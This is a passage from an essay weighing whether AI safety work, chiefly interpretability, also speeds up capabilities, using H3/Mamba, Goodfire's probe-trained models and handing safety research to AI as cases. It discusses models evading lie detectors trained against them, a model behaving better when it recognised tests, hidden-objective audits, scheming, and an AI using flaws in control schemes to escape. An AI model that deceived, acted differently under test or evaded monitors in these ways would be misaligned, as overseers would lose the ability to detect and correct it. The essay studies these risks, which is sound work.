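where Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and S and D are two kinds of memory. Given "a 2 … a", the layer can work as follows:

1. S remembers the last few symbols, so the layer still has "a" available when it reads "2".
2. The inner multiplication compares the two and lets "2" through because it came after "a".
3. D keeps "2" for the rest of the text.
4. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases "2".

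The computation this layer needs grows with n log n. At 1,000 words, n² is about 100 times as large as n log n, and at 100,000 words about 6,000 times. The practical advantage is smaller, because graphics chips run attention efficiently. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended H3 with more multiplications and a more flexible memory. In their tests, the new layer ran only twice as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but 100 times as fast at 64,000. They too chose the design with the help of tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and their model matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20% less computation.

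The table shows how H3 did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Random guessing would score 5% on the repeated-symbol test and 25% on the matching test.

| Layer | Repeated symbol | Matching pairs | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space layer) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
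| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention, H3 was three points better than Gated State Spaces and almost as good as a transformer. This is evidence that an interpretability finding helped people design a better network. But in the last column, where the models had two attention layers, an older layer that failed the induction test did almost as well as the one designed to pass it, presumably because the attention layers could do the recalling. This matters because nearly all the large models that came later kept some attention.

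Nanda's rule also leads to a different result here than Hobbhahn and Chan's. The induction-heads paper greatly improved understanding of language models, so it would easily pass Nanda's test. But it also offered a basic insight into how transformers work, the kind of finding that Hobbhahn and Chan would have circulated privately first.

### Whether the advance lasted

When H3 came up in an online discussion in 2023, Chan replied that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited earlier interpretability work for other advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or kept helping as models grew. Most clever changes to neural networks stop helping in larger models. He added that because so few advances last, a single exception could have a very large effect.

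Chan's factual claim was reasonable at the time, but very large models now use architectures descended from H3. The first of these was Mamba, introduced by Gu and Dao (2023). Dao was also a lead author on the H3 paper. Gu and Dao called H3 the basis of the best-known state space designs, and made Mamba by merging H3's layer with the one that normally follows it. They also used induction heads as one of their two main examples of what earlier models lacked. Mamba learned the induction task on texts of 256 tokens and could still do it perfectly on texts of a million tokens.

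However, Mamba's main improvement was to adjust what it stores and forgets according to the token it is reading, whereas H3 treats every token by the same fixed rules. Gu and Dao tested this on a task in which a model has to copy some tokens and ignore others scattered between them. H3 scored 57%, but 99.7% when its memory was replaced with Mamba's. Mamba's memory scored 97% even without H3's multiplications. Gu and Dao also showed that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of the same idea, and those networks long predate the discovery of induction heads.

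NVIDIA then built much larger models with Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, part of a line of hybrids that began with Nemotron-H. As *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains, these models use Mamba-2 for most of the layers that carry information along the text and keep a few attention layers to recall exact details. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a version with 550 billion parameters that was trained on 20 trillion tokens. On long answers, it produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other large open models, with similar accuracy. However, NVIDIA also used other methods to save computation, and the smallest advantage was over Qwen3.5, also a hybrid. NVIDIA continued the line in October with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

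A second family has a weaker connection to H3. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines Mamba-2 with the "delta rule", under which a layer checks what its memory already returns for an item and stores only the correction. Qwen3.5 uses the resulting layer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended it into Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, K3 has 69 of these layers and 24 with full attention. Zhang and colleagues credited the progress of such layers to the delta rule and to ways of forgetting old information, which they traced to Mamba-2 and two other designs. Both families also build on linear attention, which other researchers proposed in 2020 as an approximation of attention that needs less computation.

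| Design | What it owes to the work on induction heads | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Researchers designed both layers with tests based on it | State space models, long convolutions, linear attention |
| Mamba | A simplified H3 layer, and induction as a test | Adjustable memory, related to older recurrent networks |
| Nemotron 3 | Only what it inherits through Mamba-2 | Sparse layers, number formats, training methods |
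| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 | A small part, inherited through Mamba-2 | The delta rule, linear attention, other forgetting methods |

The idea of hybrids did not come from interpretability research either. Researchers had combined Gated State Spaces with attention before H3, although the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists H3 first among such hybrids. A shared test is also weaker evidence of influence than a shared design. Researchers had used matching-pairs tasks for years before anyone described induction heads, so Gu and Dao could have found the weakness of older models without Anthropic's paper.

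Chan's reply no longer holds as a general reassurance, because a design that interpretability research helped to shape is still used in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) reports that leading open models increasingly use hybrid designs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the strongest closed models do. The gains are mainly in cost, as *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) notes, but companies need cheaper processing of long texts to run AI agents for days at a time.

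It is much harder to say how much of this gain Anthropic's paper caused. Kimi (2026) announced that K3's new architecture and training methods together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, that saved the company about 145 days. Suppose that Kimi Delta Attention accounts for a tenth of the gain, and that a tenth of that is due to the work on induction heads. Anthropic's paper would then have saved the company about a day and a half. Both tenths are guesses, and somebody would probably have found a similar layer anyway, which makes the figure smaller. Steiner's test allows about 1.2 days for each year of an average alignment researcher's work. A large team wrote the paper, so the paper would pass easily if its safety benefit was average, but that benefit is just as hard to estimate.

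### Using interpretability in training

In the case of H3, interpretability researchers helped capabilities by accident. Some critics argued in 2023 that looking inside a model isn't much use for safety unless people can then change what they find. The company Goodfire wants to look inside models and change what it finds. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026 by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes a programme for controlling what a model learns from each piece of training data.

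In McGrath's example, a model trains on texts that solve arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic but starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people can often name, to estimate which parts each text would change. A person, or another model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Simply blocking the pirate-related part of each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath wrote that other methods avoid this problem.

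Goodfire's first large demonstration was about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The company trained a probe to recognise them from a model's internal activity, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when the probe found fewer. *Features as Rewards*, a Goodfire paper from the same month, reported that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way was 58% less likely to hallucinate when run with the probes, and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

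Many safety researchers object to any training of this kind. Suppose a detector catches 900 of every 1,000 false statements a model makes, and the company trains the model until the detector finds nothing. The model may have become honest. But it may have stopped making only the kinds of false statement that the detector catches, or learned to represent falsehoods in a way that the detector can't read. The detector would find nothing in any of these cases, so the company could no longer use it to tell whether the model is honest. Developers can trust a detector's warnings more if they use it only for checking. One critic argued that training first and checking afterwards is now among the best assurances that nobody has optimised a model's insides to look good. McGrath's essay lists that slow cycle as something to replace.

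Goodfire answered that the worry applies to simple versions, but that versions with modest changes had held up so far. In the hallucination work, the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new model's text, so the new model can't evade the probe by rearranging its own internal activity. This setup held up over billions of tokens of training. To the company's surprise, the probe could also still detect hallucinations inside the new model after training.

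The frozen copy closes one loophole, but the new model can still earn a reward by writing false statements that the copy would not recognise as false, much as models trained with RLHF learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. This may be a small problem for hallucinations, since people can check facts, but it would be a much larger one for deception by a system that knows more than the frozen copy. Success with one behaviour in a fairly small model is therefore weak evidence about the use that worries critics most.

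Goodfire also suggested using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run on every example, while a company can examine a model slowly and thoroughly before release. This is sensible if the two sets fail in different ways. But as McGrath acknowledged, the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learns to evade one may also evade others. He called all the proposed solutions hypothetical and wanted extensive tests before anyone used them on a leading model.

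The programme is also meant to advance capabilities. McGrath expects it to let models learn from far fewer examples and gain much more from the same computing power. He wrote that Goodfire wants to speed up alignment methods and learn new science from specialised models, not to build superintelligence. Other companies could still use the programme's methods to train general models. If the methods work, the case for them as safety research depends on whether control over what models learn improves faster than the models' abilities.

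### What interpretability has done for safety

If interpretability research does nothing for safety, it can be net negative even if it advances AI capabilities only slightly. By late 2026 there were several examples of interpretability being put to real use, most of them from inside AI companies.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic with the secret aim of exploiting known errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. The successful teams had access to the model's internal workings, and some used sparse autoencoders. But they also had its training data, which the fourth team lacked, so the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

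Anthropic later examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers found internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone. Anthropic learned that its ordinary tests could overstate how well the model behaved.

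Google has used simpler methods to prevent misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect attempts to use the company's models for cyberattacks, including in very long prompts, where earlier probes had often failed. Google put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini. A probe reuses calculations the model already does, so it takes far less computation than having a second model check every conversation.

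The ambition of fully reverse-engineering a network contributed little to these successes. DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion after trying to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reported that ordinary linear probes detected them better, including unfamiliar kinds of request. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks it could already test, and use the simplest method that works, even if that method involves no interpretability.

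In 2023, Nanda worried about a field in which people compete to improve a metric. His team now relies on measurable tasks, but it chooses them for their connection to safety, which should make capabilities externalities less likely. Others recommended something similar in 2023. One commenter argued that broad research into how networks function mostly helps capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people are working on them. The commenter thought research on a narrower subject, such as how a model represents its values, should help alignment more. The reply was that targeted work only solves problems people already know about, while broad research might reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for.

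Some critics doubt that the broad investigation will ever succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that people may never be able to explain one in terms of its smallest parts. They saw few practical results from more than a decade of work in the field, and preferred to study larger patterns of activity, as in *Representation Engineering*. Nanda himself argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach is likely to prove a model safe. He still considered interpretability useful as one safeguard among several, because it fails in different ways from tests of behaviour.

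The sceptics are persuasive about complete explanations, which no one has produced for any leading model. They are less persuasive about the whole field, since a company can learn something important from a partial explanation, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But much of the practical value comes from probes, which researchers were already training in 2016. If companies would have built hybrid models without Anthropic's paper because the main ingredients already existed, then by the same reasoning a good deal of this benefit would have come anyway.

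If interpretability research has so far had only small effects on both safety and capabilities, it is close to neutral. The absence of visible harm doesn't make it positive, and a researcher who spends three years on it gives up other safety work she could have done. Supporters of the more ambitious work have to rely on what it might achieve later, which is also when it would advance capabilities most, if Lucius and Soares are right.

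## Advancing selected capabilities for the sake of safety

In the disputes over RLHF and interpretability, most researchers treated a gain in capabilities as a downside. In 2026, some safety researchers proposed advancing certain capabilities so that AI becomes good at the skills safety research needs before it becomes much more capable in general. They mostly mean conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as what values an AI should have.

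A computer can't check an essay on moral philosophy the way it can check a proof or a program. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) argues that much of the work of reducing AI risk has the same problem. It also says that once AI can do this work as well as human experts, AI might produce far more of it than people do. How much that would help depends on whether it happens before AI becomes very dangerous.

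### Handing safety work to AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out a detailed version of the proposal in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). They expect people will eventually be too slow to check everything advanced AI does. A company may then have to let AI systems run safety research, align their successors and make most strategic decisions, while people keep the power to correct the systems or shut them down. They consider a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather have more time, but they think it may be the best option for a company that can't get that time.

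If a company does hand over to AI, they want that AI to be only slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable AI is more likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims), and it is harder to check and control. The company wouldn't need the extra capability for speed either, because AI about as clever as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as they do. But under ordinary training, a model may become good enough at philosophy and strategy only when it is far better than people at other things. Extra training in philosophy and strategy would let the company use a model that is less capable overall.

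Suppose a handover requires a conceptual skill of 100, and a model under ordinary training reaches this when its general capability is 130. Safety researchers then find a way to raise conceptual skill by 20% at every level of general capability. The company can now hand over at a general capability of about 108. But if it trains until a fixed date and reaches 130 anyway, its system will have the same general capability as under ordinary training but better strategic judgement, making it more dangerous if it is scheming. As with risk compensation, whether the work is net positive depends on how the developer responds.

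To improve the weak skills, Greenblatt and Stastny suggested that a company could pay experts for data, or train models on forecasting, which needs similar judgement but has answers that people can check later. They also suggested experiments to find out which kinds of training carry over to safety work. They acknowledged that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. They were less keen on making AI more useful in general, because success "would clearly accelerate AI progress".

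### AI that advises people to wait

Wei Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but feared this might be too hard. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, also from February 2026, he proposed making it better at high-level strategy instead. A strategically competent AI might realise it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself when nobody knows how to align the result. It could then help people arrange a pause. Dai thought strategy might be easier to teach than philosophy because the goal is clearer and companies already train models on simpler kinds of strategy.

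He preferred this to AI that refuses to work on capabilities, since a company could train the refusals away. But one commenter worried that a company could also succeed in training a model to play down the risks of building stronger AI. Another pointed out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the power to coordinate the world, and good advice from a chatbot wouldn't give them that power.

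Dai meant the approach for people who are fairly confident that near-human-level AI will be aligned, and warned that a misaligned AI could use its improved strategic ability to take over. Unlike Greenblatt and Stastny's plan, his depends on people listening to the AI's advice. An AI might do excellent alignment research for a company that ignores its advice to slow down.

Governments could pursue a similar aim with money. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests offering prizes to companies that produce helpful capabilities and promising to buy access to AI that has them. It pairs these incentives with limits on only the most dangerous capabilities.

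### The case against

One critic of these proposals argued that the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and AI research. Current models judge evidence poorly, handle messy arguments badly and are unreliable on questions without a known answer. A model without these weaknesses might be better at philosophy and at inventing new kinds of neural network. The critic cited the discovery that models reason better when a prompt includes "let's think step by step". This technique looked like a harmless way to get more out of existing models, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models.

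If AI research speeds up, projects that AI can't help with much have less time. The critic doubted that getting each new model six months early would help people in the US Congress pass bills much faster, but thought it would help an AI company a great deal. Some research may also have to happen in sequence. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four 25-year lines of work in which each step depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish any of the four, even if the project completes the other 900 person-years at once.

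Supporters can reply that the AI would do this work too. At 50 times human speed, which is roughly what Greenblatt and Stastny imagine, an AI could get through 25 years of reasoning in six months. This is a good answer for research that is mainly thinking. It doesn't apply to a campaign that has to wait for the next election, and it assumes that people can trust what the AI produces.

The critic expected trust to be the main obstacle. Models still flatter users and sometimes break their developers' rules, and a company can't safely hand its research to such a system, even if the system is good at philosophy. The critic would rather work on trust directly, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. A researcher who had helped build a set of decision theory questions replied that ordinary capabilities work has already made newer models much more helpful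 with alignment experiments, so current models are aligned well enough for extra skill to be useful.

That seems right for work that people can check, but a full handover needs much more trust. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assumed that somebody had dealt with scheming separately. They estimated that scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. Better conceptual reasoning would help such a developer mainly by letting it use a weaker AI that is less likely to scheme.

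The critic was not confident that the proposals would do harm overall, but called them an unnecessary gamble when other projects look just as promising. The reply was that almost every alignment project has some drawback, so listing alternatives doesn't show that any of them is better.

### What outsiders can add

In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a notice for the MATS research training programme, Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research said he wants to improve AI skills that are good for the future but that companies' ordinary training will probably not improve much. He accepted that many skills useful for safety, such as coding, also cause AI risk, and that companies work on them anyway.

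The reasoning behind this is that companies spend so much on making models better at programming and AI research that a few outsiders can hardly make a difference. Outsiders who try would do little harm, but they would waste time they could have spent improving a skill in models that companies neglect. On this view, safety researchers should avoid working on general capabilities mainly because the work is redundant, and only secondarily because it speeds up AI.

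Even if this argument holds, part of a gain in philosophy may carry over to AI research and speed it up. Suppose that a project makes AI good at conceptual reasoning six months sooner, and that each year of lost time adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier examples. If 10% of the gain carries over, dangerous AI arrives 10% of six months sooner. The table shows how much the project must lower the risk to be net positive.

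| Share of the gain that carries over to AI research | Days of acceleration | Fall in risk needed to break even (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 91 | 0.25 |

Someone who expects AI to do most safety research could value a six-month head start at a quarter of a point, while someone who thinks trust is the real obstacle might doubt that it is worth even a hundredth.

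The critic thought the supporters contradicted themselves. The supporters say conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it, but also that outsiders can't do much to speed up AI because companies have already found the easy improvements. If philosophy and AI research depend on the same abilities, an easy way to improve one should also improve the other.

The researcher with the decision theory questions answered that one of the few living speakers of Ainu could easily make a model much better at debating ethics in that language, although most of what the model needs for this is the same in any language. The work would hardly improve the model's debates in English. Philosophy may be similar. The researcher's team had seen older models justify a choice in decision theory with remarks such as "because 0>1", but didn't remember them making such mistakes in mathematics.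 A few examples might be enough to make a model use its existing arithmetic in decision theory.

So supporters can hold both views if the improvement comes from something the two fields don't share, but not if it comes from a better general method for training models on questions without checkable answers. If companies had missed that method, they would start using it for everything, and if they hadn't missed it, the outsiders would have added little. The researcher largely agreed that techniques spread to other uses, and preferred to collect data, for instance by giving philosophers microphones to record their discussions.

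Outsiders' work can also be more dangerous when an area is neglected. Few people are trying to train models to find flaws in the schemes that companies use to control AI, so an outsider who did this might have a large effect. The model could help researchers fix the flaws, or it could use them to escape. Such abilities are useful for a takeover but far from what companies sell, and the researcher considered advancing them a much more serious externality than speeding up AI research.

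### How far training carries over

The main factual question is how much training in one kind of reasoning improves the others. Cooper and colleagues built three tests that make part of this easier to study:

- LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. A model rates the arguments, and its score depends on how well it agrees with experts. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by 100.
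- ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about an AI that must deal with copies of itself.

The combined index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and the others 20% each. Because experts disagree somewhat, Cooper and colleagues expect even a perfect judge to score only about 85 on LMCA, so the highest realistic total is

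0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Companies trained heavily on tasks that a computer can check during that time, so either some of that training carried over to conceptual reasoning or they were also improving it in other ways. Both explanations weaken the claim that companies will neglect the skill. But the scores don't exactly match general capability, since Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many other tests, scored lower than Opus 5.

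*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an attempt to improve the skill directly by training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to match an expert's ratings of the critiques in LMCA. The experimenters split the data in five different ways and each time tested the model on critiques it hadn't seen. Training closed about half of the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In one split, 12 passes through just 262 critiques cut the model's ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053.

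Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test, the untrained model scored 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or higher out of 1, while the trained model scored none of them that high. The improvement persisted when the experimenters reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised their phrasing. In Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, although longer training helped in the one division where the experimenters tried it.

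This is good evidence that conceptual judgement is easy to improve, at least in a model of this size. The large effect of so few examples also suggests that the model already had much of the ability, as in the Ainu example. But the experimenters didn't test the trained model on mathematics, programming or AI research, so the result isn't evidence for or against the spillover that worries the critic. They also didn't test whether the model wrote better arguments. They hope to use such judges as reward models, and a company could do the same with a judge trained on expert ratings of ideas for AI research.

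Other researchers have measured how well training carries over between subjects with checkable answers. In early 2025, Tian Xie and co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Its scores also rose by 125% on one American mathematics competition and by 38% on an easier one. These percentages are large partly because the model started with low scores.

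Later that year, Maggie Huan and co-authors tested more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, but training on written solutions often made it worse at them. So the spillover from a philosophy project may depend on how the researchers train the model as well as what they teach it.

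Zhoujun Cheng and co-authors found in 2025 that some fields also benefit more than others from training elsewhere. They trained models on 92,000 problems from six fields. Mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mostly with training in the same field. This partly supports the critic's worry, because AI research depends heavily on the first three. But the problems in all six fields had checkable answers, and training a model in moral philosophy may improve its programming much less than training it in logic would.

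*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an online essay, suggests that the influence in the other direction is probably harmful. Training on checkable problems may narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It may also discourage the model from admitting doubt, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But the two models differ in many ways, and according to the essay, no known test has compared the same model's philosophy at different stages of training. If companies' training does damage philosophical ability, the two kinds of skill are easier to separate than the critic fears. However, the steady rise in index scores suggests that companies' training as a whole has not made models worse at judging arguments.

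In a more direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on philosophical critiques and an identical copy on an equal amount of unrelated text, then give both the same AI research tasks. They would need to repeat this with larger models and with both reinforcement learning and imitation. The critic promised to reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill by a method that didn't also work for other skills.

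### Building frontier models to study them

Some companies use safety to justify building more capable AI in general. In 2023, Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers need access to these systems. Experience has partly supported this argument. The safety method debate mostly failed on GPT-3, and Anthropic had to examine the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to learn that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

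But this argument supports training a model, not necessarily selling it or using it to build the next one. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, kept it for safety research, and then released it in March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. A company can't keep its models for research for long, because each new frontier model costs more to train and somebody has to pay for it. In practice, a company that stays at the frontier for research also competes for customers.

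Much safety research doesn't need a frontier model. The experiment with the conceptual judge used an open model, with Claude only for comparison. Where researchers need the strongest models, an existing company could give them access. The safety case for another frontier company therefore depends on research that its rivals wouldn't do themselves or let others do with their models, and on any good influence it has over those rivals. If the company brings dangerous AI 60 days closer and each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, these benefits must lower the risk by more than 0.16 points to outweigh the harm.

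Greenblatt and Stastny gave another reason to be at the frontier. A company with a lead of several months can spend it on safety without falling behind a more reckless one. They thought AI systems in charge of safety would probably have to stay ahead of rival projects too. But they also worried about "biases towards continuing capabilities scaling (with safety as a possible excuse)". They described leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Such leaders would use a lead to get further ahead instead of giving some of it up to reduce risk.

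### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The rule is a small example of giving up part of a lead. It also avoids the question of how far a model's skills carry over from one kind of research to another, because it delays only capabilities research and doesn't change what the model can do.

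The forecasts by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock concerned how much such a wait would slow AI development, not whether it would favour safety. Without the rule, safety researchers could presumably start using a new model on the same day as everyone else, so the rule gives them a head start only by delaying the others. If the new model made capabilities researchers 10% more productive than the old one, they would lose about 1.4 days of work over a 14-day wait, or less if they saved the tasks that most need the new model until the wait ended. Safety researchers would gain nothing directly unless they also got more computing power or more help from colleagues.

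Anthropic could check this with some of the metrics proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The paper recommends that companies compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, most simply by testing models on tasks from each and surveying staff. Records of computing use would show whether safety teams used the computing power that capabilities teams left free during the wait. If that computing power went to capabilities experiments with the previous model, the rule probably achieved less.

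The paper also suggests randomised trials, which take more effort. Anthropic could give the new model to a random half of its safety projects during the wait, while the rest kept the old one, and then do the same with capabilities projects afterwards. If the new model speeds up capabilities work by 20% and safety work by 5%, a 14-day wait delays the capabilities teams' work by 2.8 days, while immediate access saves the safety teams 0.7 days. If the model hardly speeds up either, the wait makes little difference.

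Anthropic would have to decide beforehand what counts as capabilities research. A better automated grader makes a model less likely to cheat in training and also more useful to customers, so a team could describe work on one as either safety or capabilities research. The amount of work safety researchers produce in two weeks is also a poor measure of how useful that time was, since their most useful result might be a reason not to proceed. Stronger evidence would be a case in which they found a serious problem during those two weeks and Anthropic extended the wait or retrained the model before anyone used it for capabilities research.

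## How well researchers have predicted the effects of their work

Anthropic could find out within months whether its safety teams got more done during a 14-day wait, but not whether the wait made a catastrophe less likely. Most judgements about safety research similarly involve some effects that researchers can check and others that they can't. Suppose a researcher invents a method for detecting lies inside a model. She predicts that a company will use it in a product by 2029, that nobody will use it to train models that lie better, and that it will lower the risk of catastrophe. In 2029, anyone can check whether a product uses it. Misuse is harder to check because a company might keep quiet about it, but evidence could still turn up. Nobody can yet check whether the method made a catastrophe less likely.

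Predictions about what would have happened without a researcher's work can be only partly checked. If a researcher says that someone else would have found her method within a year, and another group publishes it independently after eight months, she was right. If nobody does, she may have been wrong, or other groups may have dropped the idea after reading her paper.

A researcher's record on predictions that can be checked is the best evidence about whether to trust her other predictions. This evidence is indirect, since she could be good at predicting which methods companies adopt and bad at predicting whether adoption helps. But the net effect of her work depends on adoption, timing and misuse, so if she is usually wrong about those, she will get the net effect right only by luck.

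### What safety researchers believe about their field

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the results of a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on two online forums, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most were under 30, and about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more. Rating statements on a five-point scale, respondents generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done" and that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". However, they expected the field as a whole to see the two as incompatible.

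AE Studio suggested that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work hardly adds to the speed, but the two survey statements don't test this. Someone who thinks alignment work speeds up AI a great deal could still disagree with both because she thinks the benefits are larger. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so anyone who agreed with the first statement would have to reject nearly the whole field. About two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development, so they weren't indifferent to its speed.

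The researchers guessed wrongly what their colleagues thought about capabilities externalities, though they guessed accurately which research directions their colleagues favoured. Perhaps those who worry most about these externalities also write about them most.

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. That is nearly the opposite of the complaint that safety work speeds AI up. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports a poll of only 14 researchers and calls for more accurate tracking of where the field disagrees. Better tracking would need more precise questions. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II* wrote that his answer to "Benchmarks will become useless" could be anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending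 on how many benchmarks the statement covered and how useless they had to become.

Disagreement among experts limits how reliable they can be. If 60% of informed researchers think a project is net positive and 40% think it is net negative, at most 60% of them are right. The same applies to estimates of an effect's size. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI differed by a factor of about five, so at least one was off by a factor of more than two. Experts who agree can still all be wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

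### Predicting the results of experiments

Experts can predict the results of some experiments well when their forecasts are averaged. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better, so a safety researcher would probably get a better prediction by averaging the forecasts of ten colleagues than by asking the most famous one.

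AI experts did worse at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked 25 language model specialists which had scored better. Five specialists covered each of five topics, including alignment. The majority view was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Yet individual specialists agreed with the majority 75% of the time. They may have been making the same mistakes, since they often preferred a mathematically complex idea that didn't work.

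This result is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' accuracy runs from about 34% to 64%. Wen and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, and the specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each. The best specialist on each topic did better, but the team identified these people by their scores on the same pairs, so some of them were probably lucky. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search for related papers. It was right for 64.4% of the difficult pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than chance.

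Newer models need no such training to beat chance. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, showed five models a machine-learning program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. But the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. This may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where people propose only changes they hope will help.

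All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Even an ideal forecaster with limited information would do this, because an uncertain forecast should stay closer to the average. A safety project with an enormous effect will therefore usually look only somewhat unusual beforehand.

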